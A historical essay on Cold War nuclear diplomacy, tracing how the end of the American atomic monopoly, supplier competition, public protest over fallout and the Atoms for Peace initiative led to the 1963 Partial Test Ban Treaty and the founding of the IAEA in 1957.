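In the notation used for the Baruch Plan, the Soviet bomb raised R, the American loss from an arms race. It also lowered C, the loss from being cheated, but only for agreements that let both sides keep many bombs. A few hidden bombs make little difference when both sides openly keep hundreds, but they could decide a war if both have promised to keep none. The end of the monopoly therefore made limited agreements more attractive but did little to make complete disarmament more attractive.

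The immediate result was an arms race. In January 1950, four months after learning of the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. By Krige's figures, the American stockpile had reached 18,638 weapons by 1960. The two governments did not sign a treaty against testing in the atmosphere until 1963, fourteen years after the monopoly ended. That is a long delay for a condition that supposedly made cooperation possible, and it suggests that the military effect does not explain much of what happened between 1953 and 1957. In the early 1950s, the United States had the money and factories to try to recover its superiority.

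### Other suppliers and the cost of refusing

Canada started its first reactor in September 1945 and a much larger one in 1947. The Soviet Union had a research reactor running by the end of 1946 and connected a small power reactor to the grid in June 1954. Britain began building a power station at Calder Hall in 1953 and opened it in 1956. American reactor technology was still a military secret at the end of 1952. When Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission announced in October 1953 that the United States would build a full-scale power reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, U.S. News and World Report described an international race that Britain had already joined and Russia was probably entering.

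In 1947 a government that wanted a reactor and could not get American help had to build one itself. By the mid-1950s it could also ask Britain, Canada or the Soviet Union. If one of them agreed to help, the United States would have no say in how the fuel was used.

Suppose a supplier that withholds a technology loses 10 units if the recipient gets it elsewhere and nothing if the recipient goes without. If the recipient has probability p of getting it elsewhere, the supplier's expected loss from withholding is 10p. If the supplier shares the technology under safeguards, it loses 4 because the recipient might misuse it but gains 2 in influence, for a net loss of 2. Sharing is better when 10p is greater than 2, or p is above 0.2.

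At p = 0.05, the loss from withholding is only 0.5, and the supplier should keep its secrets. At p = 0.5, the loss is 5, and sharing is much the better choice even though the risk of misuse hasn't changed. The supplier doesn't have to become more generous or less worried to prefer sharing. A one-in-four chance that the recipient will find another source is enough.

The example leaves out several things that mattered in the 1950s. It treats p as fixed, but a supplier can lower p by persuading other suppliers to refuse too, or raise it by starting a competition for customers. Influence is also worth less when suppliers compete, because a recipient with other offers has less reason to be loyal. A country that accepts safeguards on one reactor may still get a second one elsewhere without them. The supplier may also gain from sales and learn things about the recipient. Krige shows that when American,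 British, Canadian and Soviet scientists described their reactors to each other at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, they also used the conference to find out how far their rivals had got.

The largest omission is harm to other countries, because the 10 and the 4 are only the supplier's losses. If the recipient builds a bomb, its neighbours may suffer far more than the supplier, so a decision that is sensible for the supplier can still be bad for the world.

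### The Act of 1954

Congress abandoned the policy of waiting when it passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August. One aim of the act was to share the benefits of peaceful atomic energy with "cooperating nations", within the limits of national security. American firms could now export reactors. The Commission could give other countries restricted data on refining uranium, reactors and even producing fissile material, but not on designing or making weapons.

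To get any of this, a country first had to sign an "agreement for cooperation" under section 123 of the Act. It had to guarantee that it would:

- maintain the security safeguards set out in the agreement;
- not use the material for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose;
- not pass the material or restricted data to unauthorised people, or outside its own jurisdiction except as the agreement allowed.

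The President then had to state in writing that the agreement would not pose an unreasonable risk to American security, and the agreement had to remain before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days.

In 1954 Congress repeated the 1946 rule that there would be no exchange of restricted data until effective international safeguards existed, but added "except as authorized by section 144", the section that allows the exchanges. A country could now get access by giving guarantees of its own, without waiting until the whole world was under control.

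Turkey signed the first agreement in June 1955, and many other governments soon signed similar ones. The United States agreed to lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 for research reactors, contained in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. That is about a quarter of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA later treated as a significant quantity, and the enrichment was too low for a practical bomb. One would expect these terms from a supplier that wanted the influence in the example and was trying to keep the risk well below 4.

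Besides foreign competition, another reason for the Act was that the Commission wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations at home. They could not do this while the technology was secret and entirely government-owned. Three weeks before Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, the Commission had drafted two bills, one to let private industry in and the other to release more information. Some version of the law might have passed even without foreign rivals. But firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse saw little profit in nuclear power and were unwilling to develop it without financial guarantees. Krige reports that officials therefore appealed to Cold War rivalry, arguing that the country's prestige and technological leadership were at stake.

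### Would a monopolist have made a better offer?

A sole supplier should be able to get stricter terms than one of several, so losing a monopoly seems unlikely to improve the prospects for international rules. Gheorghe (2019) makes a version of this argument in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. Buyers can play competing suppliers off against each other, and a supplier that insists on strict safeguards may lose the contract to one that doesn't. She argues that great powers restrain this market best when there is only one great power, and worst when there are several in intense rivalry. Seven of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons by 2014 did so before 1975, when suppliers had no effective common rules.

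Her point seriously weakens the simple version of the worked example. Suppose competition forces the supplier to relax its safeguards, and the risk from sharing rises from 4 to 7. The net harm from sharing is then 5, and sharing is better only if p exceeds 0.5. More suppliers make refusal less effective, but they also weaken the conditions each supplier can impose, and the recipient may not accept useful safeguards.

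But Gheorghe is explaining why states do or do not get the bomb, not why suppliers start to share under rules. Her period with a single great power, 1991 to 2014, began after the main institutions already existed. When the United States had its atomic monopoly in the 1940s, it could have asked almost anything in return for a research reactor, but it offered none. A monopolist has little reason to make an offer while refusal still works, even though it could impose the best terms.

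Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author credit the American lead in nuclear technology. In their account, the United States used this large advantage to make binding commitments to peaceful use under Eisenhower's programme. They warn that intense competition makes such commitments harder to believe, because a country that fears being overtaken is tempted to break them. There is good evidence that the lead mattered. When Eisenhower's aides planned how much fissile material to offer an international pool, they suggested an amount that the United States could spare but "which it would be difficult for the Soviets to match".

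Eisenhower made his offer more than four years after the Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but the United States was still far enough ahead to become the dominant supplier of civil nuclear technology in the 1960s, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*. The timing best fits a combination of two conditions: rivals were close enough to make refusing to share pointless in the long run, and far enough behind that the United States gave up little by sharing. One case can't show that both conditions were needed, but either one alone fits the record poorly. In 1946, for example, the United States had the lead but no close rivals, and it refused to share.

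### Sharing to hold the blocs together

In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) attribute nuclear sharing and the cooperation that followed to each superpower's relations with its own allies and clients. They argue that Soviet attempts to shame the United States pushed it to share peaceful nuclear technology, which Washington hoped would keep its clients loyal and attract new ones. The Soviet Union then tried to outdo the American programme with its own. After both had spread the technology, the superpowers worked together on the IAEA to limit the danger that sharing posed to their dominance over weaker states.

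This account explains, as the military one does not, why the IAEA's safeguards applied to other countries' reactors while both superpowers' arsenals grew. If the superpowers had cooperated mainly because each could now destroy the other's cities, their early agreements should have limited their own arsenals. The Act of 1954 also fits this account. In the same section that opened up reactor data, Congress allowed the Defense Department to give allies information on the size, effects and delivery of atomic weapons, so that they could plan and train alongside American forces. This provision, which was unrelated to electricity, had a lot to do with holding an alliance together.

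Much of Colgan and Miller's explanation depends on the loss of the monopoly, so the two explanations do not really compete. Without reactors to offer, the Soviet Union could not have outbid anyone, and the United States would have had no need to coordinate with it. However, the order of events counts against a purely commercial reading. Eisenhower made his offer in December 1953, before the Soviet Union had connected a power reactor to the grid or announced its own programme of reactor aid. He may have expected Soviet competition, but he was not yet losing customers to it.

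Shaming is the exception, since it required no Soviet technology. Gromyko called for a ban on the bomb in June 1946, before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own. He needed only foreign audiences who disliked American bombs, and by 1953 the White House was worried about those audiences. Eisenhower had recruited C. D. Jackson from Time Incorporated to help sell the new programme, which Jackson valued as a "direct challenge to the Soviets' near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda".

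## Public pressure for peace

Jackson's complaint about Soviet peace propaganda shows that the White House took foreign opinion seriously in 1953. The claim about three conditions includes the stronger idea that governments agreed partly because people who had lived through the war wanted peace. For that to be true, their wish for peace had to influence the few officials who negotiated, and it could do so in several ways.

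Voters can punish a leader who refuses to negotiate, though few people vote on arms control alone. Allies can be less cooperative about bases and joint policies, and neutral states can embarrass a great power at the United Nations. Scientists can contradict a government that calls a weapon test harmless, or tell it privately that a ban would work. When two rivals compete for other countries' good opinion, each may worry about being the one that refuses an agreement. Soviet leaders faced no contested elections and controlled their own press, so only pressure from abroad was likely to influence them much.

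All of this makes it more damaging for a government to be seen refusing a treaty, but a government can avoid a treaty without being seen to refuse it. Suppose a government rates the harm from a treaty at 5, in lost military advantage, and the harm from open refusal at 8, in lost votes and offended allies. It should sign rather than refuse. But if it can make an offer that its rival is sure to reject, so that most people blame the rival, the harm may be only 2. Public pressure therefore produces negotiations much more easily than agreements, unless the public can tell a serious offer from a sham.

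### Opinion and the atomic scientists in the 1940s

Truman committed the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this early commitment to domestic pressure. They also report that Baruch became obsessed with the smallest shifts in support for his plan. But several powerful officials who backed international control cared more about the popularity of negotiating than about reaching an agreement. They thought talks would satisfy the public, and they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

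American public opinion left policymakers considerable freedom. In polls in September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. At least 60 per cent must have held both views, which are less inconsistent than they look, since people can want to keep a lead they expect to lose. In October, 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council, and 67 per cent supported an agreement among the main countries never to use atomic bombs in war. The more popular option did not include inspections, so it was closer to what Gromyko later proposed than to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The polls showed politicians that people wanted an agreement, but not whether they would support a workable one.

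Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the public sphere mattered but was poorly informed and open to manipulation. By October 1947, about 60 per cent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, nearly two years before its first test. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this error comparable to that of Groves, who expected the Soviet bomb too late. That seems unfair to the public, because Groves had all the secret information and was wrong by about sixteen years, while the public was wrong by a few.

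Secrecy kept the public ignorant not only of Soviet progress but also of how destructive an atomic war would be. In the autumn of 1945, Groves shocked a public hearing by remarking that such a war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. A later report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of the danger of impressing the horrors of atomic war on democratic peoples while the populations of police states remained unaware of them. Officials also leaked information to the press. Groves may have been the source of the spy stories of February 1946, which increased support for a bill to put atomic energy under military control, although historians also suspect the FBI. In June, Baruch's team told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept Gromyko's plan, because it did not want to reject the plan openly so early in the talks.

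The atomic scientists were the most effective campaigners on the other side. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and the movement reached the public through articles, interviews and radio talks. Oppenheimer carried many of the movement's ideas into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The scientists had also correctly warned in 1944 and 1945 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years.

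The scientists had little power over decisions, even though they were right. George Kennan met some of them in August 1946 and called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Truman and the people around him set the policy, so the scientists found no effective response when the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment took them by surprise. Their foreign contacts also made them easy to accuse of disloyalty. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin.

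### Bravo and fallout

Public pressure achieved more after 1954, when people had a specific complaint that a specific agreement could resolve. The Bravo test at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as the testers had expected. A military analysis from that May found that such an explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life (collected in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

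A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was about 80 nautical miles to the east. Krige describes how white radioactive ash fell on it for nearly three hours. Most of the 23 men aboard suffered nausea, skin irritation and hair loss, and one died that September.

Fallout gave people a reason to object to nuclear testing even in peacetime. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that these tests harmed anyone's health, but its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into food. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In 2001 an American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000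 deaths.

Protest grew in many countries at once. In November 1957 a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), published a newspaper advertisement calling on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In Britain, the marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

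Scientists from both sides of the Cold War also began to meet privately. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences that followed let American and Soviet scientists regularly discuss problems such as how to detect nuclear tests, without committing their governments to anything.

### The moratorium of 1958

Eisenhower understood the damage to the American image almost immediately. In May 1954 he told the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he suggested that accepting a halt in testing could put the Russians on the spot. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. Voters gave him little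 reason to do so, since Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent in 1956, made a halt to testing a key issue of his campaign and lost in a landslide.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests. Four weeks later Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a group of advisers that the United States could lose major allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain if it failed to act on arms control. He asked whether better nuclear weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries ran some last-minute tests and then stopped that autumn.

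In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Wittner calls growing public concern a key factor behind this moratorium. The documents support him because they record closed meetings, where Dulles and Eisenhower had nothing to gain by exaggerating their respect for world opinion.

But the United States also had little to lose militarily from a halt by then. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had reported in March that by the end of 1958 the country should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a ban would help to preserve its lead. A conference of experts from both blocs finished its work in Geneva the day before Eisenhower's announcement and reported that monitoring could detect most tests. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed hard for a ban, but Britain still wanted something in return. Eisenhower and Strauss agreed to give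 it information on weapon design, which would assure its participation. Public pressure seems to have settled the decision after the President's scientific advisers had made a halt respectable.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, but Kennedy put off atmospheric ones until the following spring. Wittner, writing for the History News Network, says renewed protest had rattled Kennedy. If so, protest delayed the atmospheric tests by some months but did not prevent them. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons during 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons.

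### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy and Khrushchev both said they wanted a ban on all tests, and both became keener after the Cuban missile crisis, but they could not agree on how many inspections the United States could carry out on Soviet territory. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and the co-chair of SANE, became an unofficial go-between. He spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December 1962 and six hours in April 1963. At the second meeting, Khrushchev was angry about the American demand for more inspections, but Cousins persuaded him to accept that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering a new approach to the Russian people, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used.

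Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. By then, eight non-aligned countries were taking part in disarmament talks in Geneva alongside five from each bloc, according to ADST (2016), an association that records the recollections of American diplomats. But the three nuclear powers settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty among themselves in Moscow that July. The treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Dean Rusk, Andrei Gromyko and Lord Home signed it on 5 August (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

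Governments thus gave up the tests that put fallout into other people's food and kept the ones that mostly did not. We would expect this if public alarm had produced the treaty, but also if governments had banned only the tests they could reliably detect. A country could detect an atmospheric explosion from outside Soviet territory but might mistake an underground one for an earthquake.

The United States proposed a nuclear test ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959 and returned to the idea of a limited ban in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected a limited agreement until late spring 1963. People had been protesting against fallout for years by then, so the protests alone can't explain why he changed his mind.

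Burr and Montford describe several other motives. Soviet leaders feared an independent West German bomb. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was about to become a nuclear power. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only nation refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". If so, world opinion mattered to Khrushchev mainly as something he could use against a rival. Kennedy also worried about China, and in March 1963 he said publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Burr and Montford count this fear of proliferation among his central motives, alongside international opposition to testing.

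Competition for world opinion sometimes got in the way of agreement. In January 1959 John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, suggested offering to ban atmospheric tests while allowing underground ones. Dulles objected that the United States had to keep proposing a complete ban on American terms, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept it, because a smaller offer would let the Soviet Union break off the talks and leave Washington with the blame. Eisenhower made the smaller offer anyway in April, and the Soviet Union rejected it on the grounds that it wanted a complete ban.

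Wittner's account of Cousins shows that a private citizen made a difference in 1963. He quotes Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, who thought the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech on its own. However, Kennedy already wanted a treaty when he asked Cousins to carry his message. Cousins helped a willing president reach an agreement, which is easier than forcing an unwilling one. The wider movement probably had more influence at the end, when the treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Years of campaigning had made the cause popular, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped their opposition in return for promises about further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

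Wittner acknowledges in Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that governments moved their tests underground after the treaty, and that popular pressure to stop them weakened once fallout was no longer a major concern. Burr and Montford are harsher, crediting the treaty with a real public health success but saying that it made new weapons easier to develop by making underground tests routine. China and France refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

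The movement grew in response to a new harm that governments were causing in peacetime, and it shrank when they stopped. It owed little to people's exhaustion after the Second World War, which had ended nine years before Bravo exploded.

### Campaigns run by governments

Governments organised some of the public demand for peace. In March 1950 a Soviet-backed peace organisation meeting in Stockholm issued the Stockholm Appeal, which called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons and for the first government to use them to be treated as a war criminal. The organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, including those of almost the whole adult population of the Soviet Union. Refusing to sign was dangerous there, so those signatures are weak evidence of what the signers thought. The appeal also suited Soviet strategy, since the Soviet Union had tested only one bomb by then and the United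 States had hundreds. But many people in western Europe and elsewhere signed sincerely, and the White House could not dismiss their fear of war just because it was useful to the Soviet government.

The American campaign began after a panel under Oppenheimer warned in January 1953 that the Soviet Union would one day have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many more the United States had, and that the public was dangerously complacent about this. The National Security Council responded with Operation Candor, a plan to tell Americans more about the nuclear danger. Chernus's *Candor And Korea* shows that officials wanted people to be frightened enough to pay for defence, but not so frightened that they might panic or lose their enthusiasm for a long cold war. C. D. Jackson, whom the Council asked to start the operation, hoped to adjust the public to "an enduring condition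 of national emergency".

Operation Candor was meant to produce one or more presidential speeches, and it eventually produced the one that Eisenhower gave to the General Assembly that December. According to Chernus, the campaign had nothing to do with proposing disarmament, and the administration had decided against any serious initiative on it. The campaign therefore promoted vigilance at least as much as peace. Officials added hope to the message because fear alone was hard to live with and foreign audiences needed to hear about more than American strength. In the closing lines of the speech, *Atoms for Peace* (1953), Eisenhower also offered "the desire and the hope for peace".

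### Peaceful atoms and the arsenal

Krige makes the strongest version of the charge that this was political cover, writing that Eisenhower's programme was intended to distract attention from the build-up of increasingly lethal nuclear weapons. The size of that build-up is well established. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and, for weapon numbers from 1963, the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010).

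| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 15,977 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 |

Between 1953 and 1960 the number of weapons grew sixteenfold and their total power about 280-fold. The stockpile kept growing after the test ban and peaked in 1967, but its total power never returned to its 1960 level because the average weapon had become much less powerful.

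The timing of Eisenhower's speech fits the charge that it was a cover. In March 1953, he and Dulles had agreed that the taboo on using nuclear weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. On 30 October, less than six weeks before the speech, the administration approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons like any other munitions.

Worry about Soviet peace propaganda, already present in 1953, explains Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech better than the outcry over the Bravo test. Krige presents the speech as a response to the test and to Eisenhower's remark about skunks and warmongers, and dates both to the spring of 1953. According to Burr and Montford, both happened in 1954, so the outcry over the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat contaminated by the test, cannot have prompted a speech given three months earlier.

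The build-up also probably did not need this kind of cover at home. The stockpile had almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953, before anyone in the White House was talking about peaceful uses of atomic energy. Eisenhower spent much of 1953 asking Americans to accept high military spending and the postponement of tax cuts, which does not suggest that he was trying to hide an arms programme. In the speech, he told the General Assembly that the American stockpile was growing daily. The government kept the totals for 1949 to 1961 secret until 1993, and that secrecy probably did more than any speech to prevent an argument about them.

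The charge of propaganda is more convincing when applied to opinion abroad. Allied governments had to defend their ties to a country that was making thousands of bombs, and an offer of reactors and medical isotopes made that easier. The Eisenhower Library gives a kinder account, in which Eisenhower went to the United Nations because he was deeply concerned about the arms race and felt a moral duty to warn the world. He could have felt this way and still valued the propaganda. His motives also had only a limited effect on what followed, because he had made the offer in front of the whole General Assembly. The United States would have lost much of the goodwill it had just gained if it had dropped the offer, and a flat refusal would have damaged the Soviet Union's claim to be the party of peace.

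## How the International Atomic Energy Agency was agreed, 1953 to 1957

Eisenhower's offer of 8 December 1953 gave few details. He asked the governments "principally involved" to begin giving uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, as far as "elementary prudence" allowed. The agency would store the material, protect it from seizure and allocate it to peaceful uses in medicine, agriculture and electricity for countries short of power. He left the size of the contributions to private talks and said the Soviet Union would have to take part.

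*History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Fischer, 1997) dates the idea for the agency to September 1953. Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked for the agency until 1981, so he knew the events well but was not a neutral judge of them.

The common pool, or "bank", had a military purpose. If both superpowers kept contributing to it, their stocks would shrink until neither could deliver a knock-out blow against the other. Eisenhower expected this to be very slow. In his bleaker moments he thought the United States might have to keep up its military strength for forty years.

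### Why a small start avoided the problem of 1946

By 1953 both superpowers had been making fissile material for years, and nobody could have shown with much confidence that neither had hidden any. Suppose a country has made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and claims to have handed it all over. If inspectors can reconstruct its past production only to within 10 per cent, it could have secretly kept 100 kilograms, or four significant quantities. Under a treaty abolishing the bomb, that hidden material could decide a war. If the country instead promises to donate 50 kilograms, the agency only has to weigh and analyse what arrives. It doesn't have to account for the rest of the stockpile, because the country never promised to give it up.

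Donations also made it easier to decide who should go first. In 1946 the Soviet Union had secrets to reveal and the United States had bombs to dismantle, and nobody could divide those into matching steps. By 1953 both had fissile material, which they could hand over in instalments. Either could stop if the other did, so a government whose rival cheated would lose one instalment at most. The end of the American monopoly helped, since the Soviet Union could not have contributed to the pool before it had fissile material of its own.

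Equal instalments, however, demanded a greater sacrifice from the country with the smaller stock. If one country has 1,000 kilograms and the other has 100, a gift of 50 kilograms takes a twentieth of the first country's stock and half of the second's. Eisenhower's aides had wanted a figure that the Soviets would find hard to match, and Soviet officials could work out that equal contributions would take a larger share of their stock.

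Starting small also meant that no single government could block the agency, which proved to be its most important advantage. The authority Baruch had proposed made no sense without the Soviet Union, because it would have left the United States' main rival uncontrolled. An agency that supplied reactor fuel and advice could open with whichever countries wanted to join.

The first step would do almost nothing about existing weapons. Eisenhower was betting that cooperation on something easy would improve relations enough to make an agreement on those weapons possible later.

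### Moscow refuses and Washington goes ahead

On 11 January 1954 Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador a note proposing private talks, starting with the agency. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential background paper, describes what followed. The Soviet government said it would talk if every second meeting dealt with its own proposal, an unconditional promise never to use nuclear weapons. Molotov also wanted Communist China included in any wider talks, but Dulles refused.

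Molotov gave his full answer in Geneva on 27 April. He argued that small contributions would not reduce the amount of material going into weapons, and might lead the world to neglect the more urgent task of banning the bomb. He also argued that spreading nuclear power stations would increase the world's supply of weapon material, because they produce it as a by-product. He concluded that governments had to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before they discussed peaceful uses.

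Molotov was right about the physics. Gerard Smith, an American official who worked on the talks, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed than he was. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop stockpiles of weapon-grade material from spreading, the Americans could only reply that "ways could be found". Molotov had a weaker case for banning the use of nuclear weapons, because nobody could verify a promise not to use them and a ban would have suited the side with fewer bombs. The United States objected that an aggressor might attack in the hope that the promise would delay a nuclear response.

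Dulles replied on 1 May that the agency was never intended as a measure for controlling weapons. This was a retreat from Eisenhower's statement to the General Assembly that the agency should begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles. Bechhoefer and Stein, two American participants in the negotiations, point out the inconsistency in a footnote in *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957). They also quote Strauss, who was still saying in 1956 that the agency would divert "important amounts" of material from arsenals.

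Dulles added that the United States would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. It turned first to Britain and Canada, then to France and the main uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc: South Africa, Australia, Portugal and Belgium, which controlled the Congo's mines. That autumn, an American delegate told the General Assembly that Moscow was keeping the door open only "a tiny crack", according to a United Nations summary record.

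The plan changed when the United States went ahead without the Soviet Union. There was no point in locking up American material while the Soviet Union kept all of its own, so in November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the agency act as a clearing house. It would match countries that wanted fuel with countries that had it, without holding any itself.

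### Moscow changes course

The Soviet position moved a little at a time. The State Department paper records these steps:

| Date | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| 27 April 1954 | Governments must renounce the use of nuclear weapons before discussing peaceful uses |
| 22 September 1954 | Willing to examine American ideas for preventing diversion to weapons |
| 29 November 1954 | Talks on peaceful uses can proceed without a prior promise on weapons |
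| 18 July 1955 | Will join the talks and give 50 kilograms of fissile material, but suppliers should deal directly with recipients |
| 1 October 1955 | The agency should hold material itself and employ its own inspectors |

The simplest explanation for Soviet participation is that the Soviet Union could no longer prevent the agency by refusing to join. In 1946, its refusal was enough to end the Baruch Plan. But by the spring of 1955, the United States, Britain and Canada had a draft Statute, and five other governments were commenting on it. By staying out, the Soviet Union would only have lost its say in the rules. Consistent with this explanation, *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that Soviet leaders saw opportunities for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy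 around the world.

The last step is harder to explain, because in under three months the Soviet government went from favouring a mere broker to favouring an agency with inspectors. The State Department thought a technical meeting in Geneva might have helped. From 22 to 27 August 1955, experts from six countries, including the Soviet Union, discussed how to stop anyone diverting reactor material to weapons. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American team, had the impression that the Soviets now accepted that control might be feasible, though they showed no enthusiasm for it. Also, the safeguards would apply to countries that received help, and the Soviet Union did not expect to be one of them.

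### The Geneva conference of August 1955

That meeting followed a much larger one in the same city. Strauss had suggested an international scientific conference in December 1953 for its propaganda value, and the Americans at first planned a fairly small meeting in the United States. According to Krige, Rabi and others persuaded them to make it a real exchange of technical information under the United Nations. The conference ran from 8 to 20 August 1955, and about 1,500 delegates presented more than 1,000 papers.

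The conference was Soviet scientists' first chance since the war to meet Western colleagues at a scientific meeting outside the Soviet Union. Governments competed to release secrets. France published the chemistry of reprocessing, which left enrichment and bomb construction as the only major secrets.

The Soviet Union had already agreed to join the negotiations three weeks before the conference opened. The conference mainly affected countries with no nuclear industry. Many started research programmes afterwards and took more interest in the proposed agency, encouraged by some extravagant forecasts. The bargain was attractive partly because people overestimated what they would get from it. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades, and Strauss had already said that the next generation would have electricity "too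 cheap to meter".

The release of information also weakened the future agency. The agency could withhold fuel from a country that refused its conditions, but that country could still learn how to extract plutonium from what France had published.

### From eight governments to eighty-one

The eight governments had planned to finish the Statute themselves and then invite others to accept it. They sent their draft to 84 states in August 1955. When the General Assembly debated it that autumn, many delegations complained that they would have no say in the text. The eight then promised a conference open to all prospective members, and the United States invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to join the drafting group. The Soviet Union had just proposed a meeting of its own, and according to the State Department paper, Washington issued the invitations to keep the Soviets from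 taking the initiative.

The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 and produced a draft close to the final statute. On 20 September, delegates from 82 states met at the United Nations in New York to consider it. The rules favoured the drafters, since any change needed a two-thirds majority and delegations had only eight working days to propose one. Even so, about half of the amendments that came to a vote passed, and countries outside the twelve had proposed most of them. The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* calls the agency the first major international organisation that developing countries did much to shape.

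The conference approved the Statute on 23 October. Six days later Israel invaded Egypt, and Britain and France soon followed. The Soviet Union was also sending troops to crush the uprising in Hungary. Governments kept ratifying the Statute, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, after 26 of them had done so. This suggests that the agreement did not depend on a general mood of peace.

### What each side gained

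The United States gained goodwill and, more importantly, a chance to set conditions on a technology it no longer expected to contain. The Atomic Energy Commission knew that reactors could help other countries build bombs, and nobody was sure that safeguards would work. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should withdraw its offer. He concluded that it should not, because other suppliers would step in and worry less about weapons.

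The Soviet Union got a lasting place in an organisation that the United States had planned to create without it. It also proposed, and won, a requirement in the Statute that the agency take questions of international security to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch had tried to remove would still apply. In return, the Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235, in a form enriched too little for bombs, but it admitted no inspectors.

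Uranium producers had influence out of proportion to their size, especially while uranium seemed scarce. Portugal and South Africa had no nuclear power stations, but they helped to write the first draft of the Statute because they had ore. The Statute also counts uranium production as a mark of nuclear advancement when it allocates seats on the Board.

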